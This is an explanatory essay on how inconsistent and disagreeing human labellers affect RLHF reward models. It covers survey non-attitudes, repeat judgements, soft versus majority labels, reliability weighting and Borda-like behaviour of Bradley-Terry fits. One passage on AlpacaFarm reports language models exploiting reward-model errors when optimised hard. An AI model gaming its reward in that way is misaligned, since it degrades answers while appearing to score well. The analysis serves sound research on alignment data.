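Survey researchers found that people give unstable answers long before RLHF. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which people answered the same political questions twice, months apart, and on several issues their answers were only weakly related. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion, which researchers call a non-attitude. Later work by Paul Slovic and others found that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. Such a preference is real at that moment, but a different wording or context could produce a different one.

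Ghafouri and colleagues add two more types of response. A measurement artefact comes from a failure of the task, such as a labeller misunderstanding the scale or not reading the completion. A genuine preference reflects what the labeller values, although it may not be fully settled. They looked for all four types in PRISM by finding cases where the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical completions from the same model to identical prompts. There were 44 such cases, with an average gap of 35 points.

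| Type | Example, with one person's scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Accurate rules for burying a geocache (a container in a treasure-hunting game): 89 and 15 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | Neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Completion that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen labellers |
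| Genuine but unsettled | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of these cases, but the researchers coded only cases in which the scores conflicted, and they say this design can't show how common each type is overall.

Some of the conflicts may also arise because the filters matched the prompt, completion and model, but not the earlier conversation. One person thanked a model for "very helpful advice" and scored its "You're welcome" at 100 on one occasion and 50 on another. They may have been scoring the whole conversation, and given 100 when the advice was better. This would be a fault in the task, since a reward model would receive two different scores for the same text, but the scores would still reflect the labeller's opinion.

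The researchers classified all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but none of those over subjective, value-laden or creative prompts. They take this as evidence that their types are meaningful. However, they classified a conflict as a non-attitude largely because its content gave no plausible basis for a preference, so the pattern partly follows from the definition.

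They also argue that carelessness can't explain all the inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks. Labellers' demographics, politics and psychological traits didn't predict who would be inconsistent, which makes it hard to screen such people out in advance.

### When similar prompts deserve different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues ran a second test on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Nobody scored the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared each person's scores on pairs of similar prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons (36%), all of which the researchers counted as inconsistent.

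However, similar prompts can deserve different scores. The 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that the prompts in four of these pairs should receive different scores. In one pair, the first prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and the second asks for an account of the abuse over several days, including the cat's injuries and decline.

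The objection removes a large part of the 36%. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, people scored the worse prompt in these four pairs more than 15 points higher in 106 comparisons. That is what the researchers expected of a careful labeller, yet these comparisons count towards the 240 inconsistencies. (The main text defines the categories differently, but those definitions would imply more than 240 large gaps.)

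PRISM has a similar problem. Ghafouri and colleagues report 136 inconsistencies among 683 comparisons of near-duplicates, but the completions were identical in only 65 of these. In the other 71, the labeller may have given different scores because the completions differed.

The stronger evidence comes from the three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, where scores differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 comparisons (17%). In the other four pairs, people scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher than the other in 31 of 392 comparisons. Together, these 78 cases are 12% of all the comparisons, a third of the original rate.

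Even the equivalent pairs are open to dispute, because a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. In one pair, both prompts were requests for ways to make a nuclear reactor dangerous. The first mentioned overriding boron controls and "ignoring alarms", and the second mentioned manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One labeller scored them 100 and 0. On average, labellers scored the first 15 points higher, whereas random answers would have favoured neither. They may have reacted to alarming words or seen a difference that the researcher did not.

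Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software had almost the same average score, yet 22% of labellers scored them more than 30 points apart. Only 5% did so for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Perhaps labellers were less consistent on the software prompts because they didn't know how dangerous an answer would be.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent labellers affect the majority label, harmful or not harmful. They sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme compared with random sets of the same person's scores. The more consistent half of labellers rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers report that in groups of five labellers per prompt, as in much RLHF data, filtering out the highly inconsistent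 labellers flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

Nobody is asked the same question twice for this measure, so it has the same weakness as the comparison of similar prompts. A labeller who scores the more graphic story about the cat much higher than the milder one will have more varied scores on animal abuse, and so look less consistent, than one who gives every prompt on that theme a 95. The filter may therefore favour labellers who judge by topic over those who pay attention to detail.

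The 18.6% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which reports that 17 prompts changed label when the simulation used only the more consistent labellers, and 11 changed when it used only the less consistent ones. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while the two counts add up to 28, which is about the same share of 150. If the percentage combines the two counts, removing the less consistent labellers flipped only about 11% of prompts. The result shows that the choice of labellers can change the majority label, but not that the remaining labellers were more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

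### Asking the same people again

The most direct way to test whether someone's preference is stable is to show them the same two completions again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this while studying whether people like it when a language model uses what it remembers about them. Participants compared pairs of completions to queries from their own ChatGPT history. Only one completion in each pair drew on their personal information. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

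| First judgement | Same side three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People who had called a completion much better were more likely to choose it again than those who had called it slightly better, perhaps because a slight preference is easier to reverse. But with so few judgements, the 15-point difference could be due to chance. The researchers still considered the slight preferences too unreliable for testing their reward model, so they used only the clear ones.

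The other 32% of judgements may not all have been reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same" the second time. But some participants may have remembered their earlier choices, which would make their preferences look more stable than they were.

One would expect a rate of 68% if each person favoured one completion in every pair and chose it 80% of the time, independently on each occasion (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a weak preference can be defensible if the labeller is weighing real considerations differently on different days. They object to it when the labeller's choices vary with the wording of a prompt, or when the labeller never had a preference.

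Repeat judgements also help to interpret disagreement between people. If everyone leaned the same way on each pair and wavered this much, two different people would agree only 68% of the time. That is close to the 72.6% agreement between InstructGPT's labellers, though the tasks were very different. If people agreed with themselves 68% of the time but with each other only 60% of the time, then by the same calculation about one person in eight would lean the other way on a typical pair.

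The participants in the memory study judged their own queries, so they can't provide both figures. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students come closer to providing them. They matched their own answers in the other format hardly more often than they matched another student's, so lasting differences between students were probably small, unless the change of format caused much of the inconsistency.

### More than one acceptable completion

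A comparison can fail to capture a labeller's stable opinion. If someone asks when Malaysia became independent, one completion might answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* uses this example to argue that several completions can be acceptable at once. If a labeller accepts both dates but has to pick one, the data will not show that the other was also acceptable.

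The researchers therefore asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three completions as acceptable or not and to explain why. Participants could accept all three or none. The 107 prompts covered topics from Malaysian online discussions, such as language, religion and work, and three participants judged each prompt. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three completions were each acceptable to a majority. For one prompt, all three participants accepted practical advice about using Malay in a private company, and two also accepted a completion about the tension between national identity and business norms.

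The 79% is close to what chance would produce, because participants accepted 65% of all completions. If each of them had accepted completions at random at that rate, at least two completions would have had majority support for about 80% of prompts. All three participants accepted the same two or more completions for 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected by chance. The figures show that people were willing to accept several answers, but not that they agreed on which ones. The main evidence that they had thought-out reasons is their written explanations, of which the paper gives only a few examples.

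The researchers argue that people who accepted more completions were not accepting them indiscriminately, because they were no more likely to accept unpopular ones. But random acceptance would produce the same result, since the number of completions a person accepts would be unrelated to whether other people accept the same ones.

*Hidden Consensus* compares its results with a system that keeps only the most widely accepted completion. A reward model can instead give two completions almost equal scores, but training it on people's comparisons may not produce that result. If most labellers pick 1957 whenever they have to choose, the Bradley-Terry loss will push the two scores apart, even if every labeller would have accepted 1963.

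A labeller can also accept two completions and still prefer one of them. In the basil example, all five people might accept the short answer, B, while only three accept the long answer, A. A majority would still prefer A, but of the two, only B would satisfy everyone. Their rankings don't contain this information. A developer could collect it by asking each labeller, after the ranking, which completions they would be content to receive.

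## Turning several labels on one pair into a training target

Three of the five basil labellers prefer the long answer, A, and two prefer the short one, B. Whatever caused the split, the developer has to choose what the reward model will train on. Here $g$ is A's score minus B's, and $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that a labeller prefers A. Developers have four common ways to treat such a pair.

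| Treatment | What enters training | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | A over B, once | None, because a larger gap always lowers the loss |
| All five labels | A over B three times, B over A twice | 0.41 |
| Soft label | A preferred with probability 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Removal for low agreement | Nothing | Depends on other pairs |

With all five labels, the loss for the pair is

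$$-3\log\sigma(g)\;-\;2\log\sigma(-g)$$

The soft label's loss is $-0.6\log\sigma(g)-0.4\log\sigma(-g)$, a fifth of that, so both losses are lowest at the same gap. At that gap $\sigma(g)=0.6$, so $g=\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

With the majority label, the loss is just $-\log\sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the reward gap. This is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it never reaches zero. At a gap of 2, the majority label still pushes the gap up, with a gradient of magnitude 0.12, whereas the soft label pushes it down, with a gradient of magnitude 0.28. In a real reward model the gap stays finite because training stops and the same weights have to score other pairs. But this pair's majority label doesn't limit the gap, and a 5–0 vote would have produced the same label.

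Training on all five labels separately differs from training on one soft label only in how much weight the pair gets. If some pairs have five labels and others have one, separate labels give the five-label pairs five times as much weight in the reward model's loss, while soft labels weight every pair equally.

Neither records why labellers disagree. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores.

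Removing the pair avoids a misleading label but leaves the reward model without evidence about it. The model will still score A and B based on pairs that labellers agreed on, and those scores could be far apart.

### The same split across many pairs

A reward model is trained on most pairs only once or twice, so the pattern across similar pairs matters more than any single pair. Suppose 60% of people prefer the longer answer in every pair of a certain kind, and five people drawn at random from this population label each pair. A reward model that learns one reward gap for all these pairs would settle at the values below.

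| Treatment | Pairs kept | Labels favouring the longer answer | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair, chosen at random | 100% | 60% | 0.41 |
| All five labels, or a soft label | 100% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority label | 100% | 68% | 0.77 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 9% | 88% | 2.03 |

Majority voting nearly doubles the gap, and filtering for unanimity multiplies it by five. Filtering exaggerates the gap more because it removes every panel with a dissenter. Five people all prefer the longer answer with probability $0.6^5$ and all prefer the shorter with probability $0.4^5$, so the odds after filtering are the original odds raised to the fifth power.

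Reinforcement learning magnifies these differences. In the earlier calculation with $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 0.41 led the language model to produce the favoured completion about 58 times as often as the other; a gap of 0.77 would raise that to about 2,100 times.

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, studied the same effect for yes-or-no classifiers. They proved that a model trained on majority labels becomes overconfident by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of labellers. A model trained on all the labels keeps the right level of confidence. If the number of labels per item rises ninefold, the variance of its errors also falls about ninefold, compared with about threefold for a model trained on majority labels.

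Those results assume that the loss matches the way people produce labels. If it doesn't, for example because some labellers are much noisier than others, extra labels per item stop improving the first model's accuracy, while the model trained on majority labels keeps improving at its slower rate. A developer who doubts the formula in the loss therefore has a reason to use majority labels. The theory also assumes that all labellers apply the same underlying rule and differ only in how noisily they apply it, so it doesn't cover labellers with opposite tastes.

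One randomly chosen label gives the right gap because each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population (*How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025). The expected loss with a single label equals the loss with the full soft label, but each draw adds noise. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) tested this in *Same Target, Different Basins* using CIFAR-10H, the set of photographs labelled by many people. They trained image classifiers for 200 passes over the data and compared several ways of using the votes. Their main measure was the average negative log-probability that the classifier gave to people's votes, where lower is better.

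| Training target | Loss on people's votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.51 | 86.9% |
| One vote, drawn again for each pass | 0.51 | 87.0% |
| Majority label | 0.73 | 85.7% |

Training on the majority label lowered accuracy by about one point and matched the spread of votes much less closely. In a separate test, loss rose from 0.50 to 0.67 when the researchers kept each drawn vote for 50 passes instead of redrawing it. This problem should be smaller for reward models, which developers often train for a single pass. The labels were for photographs of objects, which people seldom disagree about, so the differences may not be the same size for preferences.

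### What extra labels buy

Majority votes correct independent mistakes, but the gains soon shrink. If each labeller is right 83.6% of the time, the upper estimate from InstructGPT's agreement rate, a majority of three is right with probability

$$0.836^3 + 3\times 0.836^2\times 0.164 \;=\; 0.928$$

Two more labels raise this to 96.6%, a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 9.2 points from the first two extra labels. If the developer collects only two labels and breaks ties at random, the result is right 83.6% of the time, the same as with one label.

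When people are evenly split on a matter of taste, collecting more labels will eventually show that the split is even, but it won't make the majority label more meaningful.

Extra labels also use money that could buy labels on other pairs. With a budget of 3,000 labels, a developer could put three on each of 1,000 pairs or one on each of 3,000. A simple calculation suggests the second plan is better when the reward model is learning how much some minor quality, such as politeness, affects preferences. If labels are right with probability $p$, then $n$ pairs are worth about $n(2p-1)^2$ pairs with perfect labels. The 1,000 majority labels are worth about 730 perfect ones, and the 3,000 single labels about 1,350.

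By this formula, spreading the labels over more pairs is better at any level of accuracy. It is three times as effective when labellers are almost always right, because repeated labels are then redundant, and about a third more effective when labels are close to coin tosses. Repeated labelling is better only if new pairs are expensive. At 83.6% accuracy, finding a new pair would have to cost more than about 2.2 labels. That seems unlikely for ordinary prompts, because completions are cheap to generate, but it could be true of prompts that specialists have to write.

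The calculation assumes that new pairs are as informative as the old ones, which may not hold. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a set of reward models and their training data, reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller starting set produced almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs helped steadily. The paper estimates that a human label costs between $0.10 and $0.70, so two extra labels on each of 10,000 pairs would cost between $2,000 and $14,000.

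Experiments on this choice have also favoured spreading labels, though on a different task. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three datasets in which several people named the emotion in the same piece of dialogue. In a simulation with 15 combinations of dataset and budget, spreading labels evenly over all items did better than concentrating them on fewer items in all 15, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. Each further label on an item was also less informative. On one dataset, the first additional label reduced prediction loss by 0.58 and the second by 0.22. The researchers present these as findings about particular datasets, not as a universal rule.

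According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), Dorner and Hardt found in theoretical work that labelling more items can be a better use of a large enough budget than relabelling the same ones, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons.

Both arguments concern training data in which only the overall pattern matters. A developer who wants to know how people split on a particular pair has to ask several of them, and five labels give only a rough estimate. If 60% of the population prefers A, the majority of a five-person panel will prefer B 32% of the time.

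### Meta's test with three labels per pair

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, ran a direct test of several treatments on preference data. They work on Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and their labellers judged which of two replies was more engaging. Three people independently labelled each pair in a sample from user traffic. The researchers then built three training sets:

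- **Unanimous:** only the pairs on which all three people agreed.
- **All:** every label on every pair, including contradictory ones.
- **Random:** every pair once, with one of its three labels chosen at random.

They trained two kinds of reward model on each set. The standard kind scores each reply separately, and the other takes both replies together and picks one. They then tested each model twice, once with a random label for each pair and once with only unanimous pairs. The baseline model was not trained on these labels.

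| Training set | Separate scores: random-label test | Separate scores: unanimous test | Both replies together: random-label test | Both replies together: unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.01% | 66.84% | 59.10% | 67.08% |
| Unanimous | 59.02% | 70.86% | 60.60% | 72.87% |
| All | 58.94% | 70.59% | 61.50% | 72.08% |
| Random | 60.18% | 70.96% | 60.70% | 72.50% |

On the unanimous test, the three training sets differ by at most 0.4 points for the standard model and 0.8 points for the other. Nie and colleagues give no margins of error, so there is no good reason to rank the sets. The random set did about as well as the others with only one label per pair, so the full set's two extra labels per pair made almost no difference.

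With a fixed labelling budget, the labels saved by collecting only one per pair could go to new pairs. This comparison didn't test that, because the "all" and "random" sets contain the same pairs. If new pairs would have helped, the case for single labels is stronger than the table suggests.

The unanimous set did equally well with fewer pairs. If the models did no worse than chance on pairs the labellers disagreed on, the accuracies in the table imply that at most about half of the pairs were unanimous. But the researchers had to buy three labels for every pair to find out which were unanimous.

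Nie and colleagues also conclude that developers need several labels per pair for testing. With training, the standard model's accuracy barely improved on random labels, although it rose by about four points on unanimous pairs. The other model did improve on random labels, by 1.5 to 2.4 points. Single labels are so noisy that a small test set can fail to show real progress. A test set of unanimous pairs can't show how well a model handles disagreement, because it leaves out every pair that split the labellers. A model could do better on it while predicting a large majority for every split pair.

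The researchers warn that engagement is subjective and that tasks requiring factual precision may still need stricter agreement. That's plausible, since a labeller who misses a false claim gives a wrong label. By the fixed-budget arithmetic, labelling more pairs is still better, provided mistakes are independent. That may not hold if most labellers miss the same falsehood, but a unanimity filter wouldn't help either, because it would discard the pairs on which one person caught the error and keep those on which nobody did.

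### Weighting labellers by reliability

So far every labeller has had an equal vote. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how reliable each person is without knowing any of the right answers. They developed it for noisy clinical measurements of patients. It starts from a rough guess at the true labels, usually the majority, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's error rates by comparing their answers with the current guess.
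2. Use those error rates to work out how probable each answer is for each item, and take these probabilities as the new guess.

The full method records how often each labeller gives each possible answer, separately for each true answer. This matters if, for example, some labellers overuse ties. When labellers choose between two completions shown in random order, a single accuracy per labeller is enough. The second step is then a weighted vote, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) explains. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a labeller with accuracy $a$ gets the weight $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$.

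Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara label the same 20 pairs.

| Who agreed | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| All three | 10 |
| Ann and Ben, against Cara | 6 |
| Ann and Cara, against Ben | 3 |
| Ben and Cara, against Ann | 1 |

The first guess at each pair's correct label is the majority label. Ann matches it on 19 of the 20 pairs, Ben on 17 and Cara on 14, so their estimated accuracies are 95%, 85% and 70%. Their weights are 2.94, 1.73 and 0.85.

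Those weights change one majority label. On the pair where Ann disagreed with Ben and Cara, her weight of 2.94 exceeds their combined weight of 2.58, so the probability that she is right is 59%. On the three pairs where Ben disagreed with the other two, the probability that he was wrong is 89%. When these probabilities replace the majority labels, the next accuracy estimates are 95.4% for Ann, 82.9% for Ben and 65.8% for Cara.

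If the rounds continue, Ann's estimated accuracy rises to 100%, and the final labels are her answers. Twenty pairs are far too few to justify relying on her alone. The method cannot distinguish a very good labeller from one who happened to side with the majority, and it can also underrate labellers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to MultiPref's 227 labellers and found a tail with very low reliability scores, mainly people who had labelled very few pairs.

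The method also does not account for item difficulty, so a labeller who happened to receive mostly close calls will tend to look worse than one who received easy pairs. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) contrasts it with GLAD, which estimates one ability for each labeller and one difficulty for each item.

### When a minority has its own taste

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that every item has one true answer and that, given this answer, labellers err independently. Consistent differences in taste violate both assumptions.

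Suppose the five basil labellers judge 100 pairs. On 60 of them one completion is plainly better, and all five choose it. On the other 40 the completions differ mainly in length, and the same three people always choose the longer one while the other two choose the shorter. If we measure accuracy as agreement with the majority, the first three score 100% and the other two score 60%, although nobody has made a mistake.

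An accuracy of 100% would mean an infinite weight. If the developer caps accuracy at 99%, the three people who like long answers get a weight of 4.6 each, and the two who like short answers get 0.41 each. On a pair that splits them 3–2, the probability that the longer completion is truly better is then above 99.999%, compared with a soft label of 0.6.

The weights also affect pairs outside those 40. If a later pair goes to only three of the five labellers, and two of them are the people who like short answers, a majority vote would select the shorter completion. The weighted vote selects the longer one with 98% probability, because one weight of 4.6 exceeds two of 0.41. The same low weights apply to questions that aren't about taste, so if those two labellers both noticed that an answer wrongly recommends the fridge, a single colleague who missed it would outvote them.

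If length were the issue on 60 of the 100 pairs, the two labellers' estimated accuracy would fall to 40% and their weights would become negative. Their choice of a short answer would then count as evidence for the long one.

A developer can look for this failure by checking whether labellers' supposed errors coincide. If two people each erred independently on 40% of pairs, they would both be wrong on about 16 pairs in 100, and exactly one of them would be wrong on about 48. Here both are "wrong" on 40 pairs and they never differ. Two careless people would almost never produce that pattern, but two people with the same taste would. (People who share a misconception would produce it too, so someone still has to read the completions.)

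Developers face the same question when they choose whom to hire. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's screening of labellers for InstructGPT with Anthropic's RLHF work, both from 2022. Anthropic's researchers banned a few workers who supplied very poor data, but they did not filter the rest by agreement and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

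### Reliability in models of pairwise comparisons

Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013, combines labeller reliability with the Bradley-Terry model. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes it as adding one parameter for each labeller, $\eta$, between 0 and 1. The probability that this labeller prefers A to B becomes

$$\eta\,\sigma(r_A-r_B)\;+\;(1-\eta)\,\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

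With $\eta=1$ this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If A is one point ahead, a labeller with $\eta=1$ prefers it 73% of the time and one with $\eta=0.9$ prefers it 68% of the time. With $\eta=0.5$ the labeller is equally likely to choose either completion, and with $\eta=0$ the labeller reverses every comparison.

This partly solves the problem of difficulty, because the model predicts that even good labellers will disagree when two scores are close, so someone who receives mostly close calls no longer looks careless. It doesn't solve the problem of taste, because all the labellers still share one set of scores. A person who consistently prefers short answers in a group that likes long ones can end up with an $\eta$ below 0.5, and the model then treats each of their choices as evidence that the other completion is better.

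Later versions instead give each labeller a precision. The methods that *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares treat the choices of a labeller with very low precision as nearly random, so those choices have little influence. The dissenter's choices then count for almost nothing, which is less harmful than reversing them but still removes their opinion.

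In these models, an item's score can also grow without limit if the item wins all of its few comparisons. Chen and colleagues addressed this by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real one. The same method would keep the score gap finite for the majority label on the basil pair. Adding one imaginary vote for each side to A's single vote makes the tally 2–1 and the best-fitting gap 0.69.

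Crowd-BT is usually used to rank a fixed set of items, each of which appears in many comparisons. A reward model has to score completions outside its training data, and most completions in that data appear in only a few comparisons. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated the true preference for each pair in a separate step before training. They used Dawid and Skene's method, allowing a tie as a third true answer, and removed the pairs for which a tie was most probable. They then trained language models on the remaining pairs by direct preference optimization, giving less weight to pairs on which reliable labellers disagreed.

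The results on human labels were mostly positive but modest. On MultiPref, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model, the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% with ordinary training to 46.6%, and the length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model, the Arena-Hard win rate fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

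It isn't clear that these gains came from identifying unreliable people. The method dropped 29% of MultiPref's pairs as ties, compared with 12% for the simple vote, so the gains could also have come from heavier filtering. Huang and colleagues tried to rule this out by training on data without the pairs that labellers had marked as least confident. This raised the Arena-Hard score to 45.2%, which is half of the improvement there, but produced only a fifth of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2.

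Their second dataset, HelpSteer2, raises more doubt because it doesn't identify its labellers. The researchers treated each position in the list of labels as though it were a person, which gave them six "labellers" for a dataset that about 1,000 people had labelled. The method still improved most results, which they take as evidence that the positions capture real differences in how people labelled. But much of the benefit may come from dropping or downweighting contested pairs, which doesn't require knowing who is reliable. Either way, the benchmarks measure general answer quality, so they would not show whether the trained model had become worse for people with minority tastes.

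### Random noise

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a cheap substitute for human labellers in research on RLHF. It used 13 simulated labellers, built from language models with different prompts. During training, it also reversed 25% of the labels at random, treating part of human disagreement as pure chance.

They added this noise because a single GPT-4 prompt was too consistent. Its labels differed from the majority of three others only 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. The 13 simulated labellers differed 26% of the time without the reversals and 43% with them, somewhat above the human level.

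When Dubois and colleagues optimised language models increasingly hard against a reward model trained on human labels, the quality of the answers rose and then fell, because the language models began to exploit errors in the reward model. The noisy simulated labels produced the same rise and fall, but labels from the single GPT-4 prompt did not. In further tests, the random reversals accounted for most of the effect.

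Noise also made the trained model worse. People preferred its answers to an older OpenAI model's 43% of the time when it was trained on the noisy labels, and 50% of the time when it was trained on the consistent GPT-4 labels. The starting model scored 44%. The experiment shows that random errors are enough to cause this kind of failure, but not that human disagreement is random, because the researchers chose the form of the noise.

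Noise-tolerant losses also assume that each label is reversed with some fixed probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of the labeller or the completions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a closely related model, in which a labeller either makes a genuine judgement or answers at random. A labeller who answers at random a fifth of the time would reverse about a tenth of their labels.

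One such loss replaces the usual probability of the observed label with its probability after the reversals:

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(g)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-g)\big]$$

where $g$ is now the chosen completion's score minus the other's. On the basil pair with all five labels, the best gap is 0.41 if the developer sets $\varepsilon$ to 0. At $\varepsilon=0.2$ it is 0.69, and at $\varepsilon=0.3$ it is 1.10. At $\varepsilon=0.4$ the gap grows without limit, because random reversals alone would explain both votes for B. If the reversals are real, the loss recovers what people meant. If the two votes express a taste for short answers, the correction deletes that taste, and it does so more thoroughly the more noise the developer assumes.

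A simpler method, label smoothing, replaces every majority label with a fixed probability such as 0.9. This limits the gap to 2.20, but it treats a 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote the same. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's tests on photographs, label smoothing gave a loss of 0.63 on people's votes, which was better than the 0.73 from majority labels but much worse than the 0.51 from soft labels.

Huang and colleagues' experiments include a related comparison on human preferences, although they did not test a loss built for random reversals. One of their baselines was IPO, a variant of direct preference optimization that trains the model toward a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one. With majority-style labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, IPO beat ordinary direct preference optimization by 0.3 to 9.9 points on all 12 combinations of dataset, starting model and benchmark score. This fits the idea that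 unlimited gaps do harm when labels hide disagreement, but the two methods also used different settings for $\beta$, so the fixed target may not be the only cause.

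## Whose preferences a pooled score represents

When a reward model is trained on everyone's pooled labels comparing just two completions, it gives the higher score to the one that most labellers prefer. This may not hold when there is a third completion. In the basil example, three labellers ranked the long answer (A) first, the short answer (B) second and the question (C) last. The other two ranked them B, C, A.

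### The basil example solved

Each labeller's ranking gives three comparisons. The last column of the table shows what the Bradley-Terry model predicts after fitting all 15.

| Comparison | Votes | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 to 2 | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 3 to 2 | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 5 to 0 | 100% | 82% |

A beats each of the other completions head to head, so it is the Condorcet winner. But B wins the most votes in total, with 7 (2 against A and 5 against C), compared with 6 for A and 2 for C. The scores with the lowest loss are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first and predicts that 58% of labellers prefer B to A, although 60% of them prefer A.

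Removing C from the data leaves only the 3–2 vote for A over B, so the order reverses even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. In the earlier calculation with $\beta=0.1$, training on a 3–2 vote made the favoured completion about 58 times as likely as the other. With C in the data, the same training makes B about 21 times as likely as A.

Training on majority labels also puts A first. The majority labels are A over B, A over C and B over C, and only the order A, B, C fits all three.

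B comes first in the pooled fit because it has more wins in total than A. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the derivative is zero, so each completion's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A's predicted shares are 0.42 and 0.78, which add up to 1.20, or 6 wins with five labellers. B's are 0.58 and 0.82, which add up to 1.40, or 7 wins.

To see why more wins must mean a higher score, take a completion with any score $t$ and add up its predicted shares against all three completions:

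$$f(t) \;=\; \sigma(t-r_A)+\sigma(t-r_B)+\sigma(t-r_C)$$

For A and B, this sum includes a comparison with an equal score, which adds 0.5. So $f(r_A)$ is 1.70 and $f(r_B)$ is 1.90. Since $f$ rises with $t$, B's score must be higher than A's. The argument works for any number of completions, provided that labellers compare every pair equally often.

The Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century, orders candidates in the same way. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower, so with three candidates the first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give this short proof and trace its central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Early versions assumed that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.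 This proof doesn't need that assumption, so it also covers labellers with lasting differences in taste.

### Unequal comparisons and many prompts

B's lead depends on how often C appears. If labellers compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either of them with C, A comes first. Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem covers this case if both completions in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. A completion then scores higher the more likely it is to beat a random draw from that distribution, so a completion that the language model rarely produces has little influence on the others' scores.

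Near-copies of a completion can greatly affect the pooled score. If the data include two wordings of the same clarifying question, B gets 12 wins and A gets 9. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of such variants often reflects how the developer sampled and filtered completions, not what people want. In an election the list of candidates is fixed, but as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, a language model's outputs change as developers collect data and train it.

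The Borda result no longer holds if developers choose pairs in some other way, for example by comparing strong completions mostly with each other. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for the strength of opponents, as chess ratings do. A completion that wins 70% of its comparisons against weak opponents can therefore get a lower score than one that wins 50% against strong ones.

The theorem also assumes that each completion's score can be chosen freely, whereas a reward model is one network that scores completions to thousands of prompts. Suppose most prompts in the data have a long answer, a short answer and a clarifying question, and people always split as the five labellers did. If the network can recognise only these three kinds of completion, it will learn the basil scores and rank short answers first on every prompt, including the few where labellers saw only a long and a short answer and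 mostly chose the long one. Real networks can distinguish prompts much better than this, so the Borda order only approximates what they learn.

### When majorities form a cycle

Some sets of preferences have no Condorcet winner. Suppose Ann ranks three completions A > B > C, Ben ranks them B > C > A, and Cara ranks them C > A > B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because A's score would have to be above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's.

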